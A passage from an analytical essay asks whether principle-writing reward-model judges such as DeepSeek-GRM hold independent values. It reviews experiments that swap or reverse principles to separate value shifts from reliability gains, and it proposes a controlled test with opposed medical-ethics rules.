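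Further training on those labels would push the first judge to read better and the second to change its priorities. A judge could keep independent values only on questions the labels don't cover. A high score can't be evidence of such values, because a judge gets it by agreeing with the labels.

*Judging the Justification* (2026) shows formally that equally accurate judges can earn the same reward while giving very different reasons. Clifford and colleagues similarly found that different methods of deriving principles from preference data could produce lists that differed substantially in content but reproduced the labels equally well. So even if DeepSeek-GRM's principles predict the labels, they may not be the reasons people had for their choices.

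Some researchers deliberately select criteria that agree with the preference labels. For *OpenRubrics*, a language model compared the preferred and rejected answers and wrote criteria to explain the choice. The researchers kept a rubric only if the model chose the preferred answer when using it. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on these rubrics averaged 70.1%, against 57.7% for the same base model when it simply wrote its own. The training made the judge much more useful, but the selection guarantees that the remaining criteria support the labels.

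### Experiments that change the principles

Researchers can distinguish a change in values from a reduction in mistakes by having a judge evaluate the same answers under different principles. Several did this in 2025 and 2026, though not with DeepSeek-GRM.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, built a judge that receives its principle from the user. They object to judges that choose their own principles for each prompt, because people can reasonably rank the same answers differently under different criteria. SPCT has one correct winner for each set of answers, whatever principles the judge writes, whereas the correct ranking in *RewardAnything* depends on the principle, so the judge has to follow it to earn its reward.

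Yu and colleagues' test, RABench, combines 50 principles with prompts from RewardBench. Ten language models wrote answers, four others ranked them under each principle, and two people checked every combined ranking. This left 1,002 rankings, on which existing reward models did poorly. Yu and colleagues also trained a policy model using rewards guided only by written principles, and report better safety, helpfulness and quality. Most of their principles, such as avoiding jargon, concern style, tone, structure and similar qualities. Following these principles shows that a judge can take instructions, but not necessarily that a different principle would reverse its verdict on a moral question.

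A more direct test comes from *Judging in Latent Space*, whose judge compresses its reasoning into internal representations. The researchers changed one criterion in the rubric so that it favoured a chosen answer, and repeated this for 398 pairs. The log-odds of that answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rose by 4.58 on average. For a judge that had given the answer a 10% chance of winning, a change of that size would raise it to about 91%:

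$$\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}+4.58\approx 2.38,\qquad \sigma(2.38)\approx 0.915$$

They then restored the original rubric but gave the judge the reasoning it had produced under the edited one. The log-odds still rose by 2.75, so the criterion had changed the verdict by changing the reasoning. This is much stronger evidence of the criterion's influence than a critique that merely mentions it.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges read records of what AI agents had done and label each one safe or unsafe under a written policy. They changed how much risk the judges should tolerate by replacing a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. They also reworded policies without changing their meaning, which three people confirmed, and subtracted the label changes that occurred when they reran the same prompt.

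| Judge | Verdicts changed by the lenient policy | Extra changes from all equivalent rewording | Extra changes from moving the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | −0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 6.4% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from unsafe to safe. A written policy can change what these judges prefer, and DeepSeek-V3.2 responded most. The size of the effect is partly due to the sample, because Weng and colleagues deliberately used one in which half the cases were ambiguous.

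The rewording results show a reliability problem in the same judges. For DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of verdicts beyond the usual variation. Its response to the real change was more than seven times as large, so Weng and colleagues overstate the problem when they say the judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". Still, anyone who edits one principle and counts the changed verdicts needs a control that rewords the principle without changing its meaning.

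A weaker judge may not follow a reversed criterion at all. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of rubrics for medical conversations and kept the answers fixed. Their judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, should have changed its verdicts, but did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. It seems to have been bad at checking answers against criteria in general, rather than applying values of its own. When the researchers kept the rubric and replaced an answer that satisfied it with one that violated it, the judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of cases. Another small model wrote the reversed rubrics and answers, so faulty test material may also have caused some of the failures.

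Constitutions can change a model's own answers too. *MedConstBench* (2026) gave ten models four different constitutions and scored their responses to medical dilemmas on four principles of medical ethics. Scores for beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, started high and hardly changed. Scores for autonomy and justice changed most, and no constitution improved all four scores at once. If the constitutions had only made the models more careful, every score with room to improve would probably have risen. The pattern looks more like a change in priorities. However, these models were given the constitution when they answered, whereas a policy model trained by DeepSeek's method has to learn from reward scores.

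*C3AI* (2025) fine-tuned two copies of a Llama 3 8B model on the same 11,230 conversations, one guided by 58 of Anthropic's principles and the other by 15 selected from the same list. Both copies did better on principles that discourage specific bad behaviour, such as "Avoid harmful content", than on broad positive ones. The two lists don't conflict, so the experiment couldn't show whether opposed principles produce models with opposed preferences.

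### The missing test

A decisive experiment would score the same answers under opposed principles and train a policy model on each set of rewards. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) provides a useful way to write the principles. Its constitutions contain principles for values such as honesty, privacy and autonomy, and priority rules for conflicts between them. The paper reverses one of these rules and leaves everything else unchanged. In the shorter of its two main versions, this changes one clause out of 11.

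For DeepSeek-GRM, the test could run as follows:

1. Write two lists of principles that differ in one rule. One puts the patient's choice above caution, and the other puts caution first. Add a reworded copy of each list as a control.
2. Collect medical questions with pairs of fixed answers. In some pairs the two values conflict, and in others one answer is simply wrong.
3. Have DeepSeek-GRM judge every pair under each list and with no list.
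4. Train two copies of one policy model on the same prompts, each with rewards from one of the two opposed lists.
5. Have people compare the copies' answers to new questions without knowing which copy wrote them.

If the answer that respects the patient's choice wins 70% of the conflicting pairs under the first list and 25% under the second, the rule has shifted the preference by 45 percentage points. If rewording shifts it by only five points, most of the 45-point shift comes from the rule's meaning. On the pairs with a wrong answer, the verdicts should be the same under both lists, and any improvement over using no list would be a gain in reliability. A single experiment could therefore detect both effects and compare their sizes.

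The policy models are necessary because a change in verdicts may not change how a trained model behaves. If the model writes eight answers to a question and all of them advise caution, the judge can't favor less cautious advice, whichever list of principles it uses. The prompts would have to draw out both kinds of advice.

Supplying the lists would show whether DeepSeek-GRM can follow a value, but in normal use it writes its own principles. Researchers could test these by reversing one after the model writes it, then having the model continue with the critique and scores. It might well ignore the edit, since its verdict in the cryptocurrency case contradicted the weights it had given its own principles. Researchers could also reverse the labels on the conflicting pairs and retrain the judge. If the principles it wrote then favored the opposite values, the values would be coming from the labels,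 and the model would be stating them as principles. Training the 27B judge took DeepSeek about 35 hours on 128 A100 chips, so the company could run this experiment.
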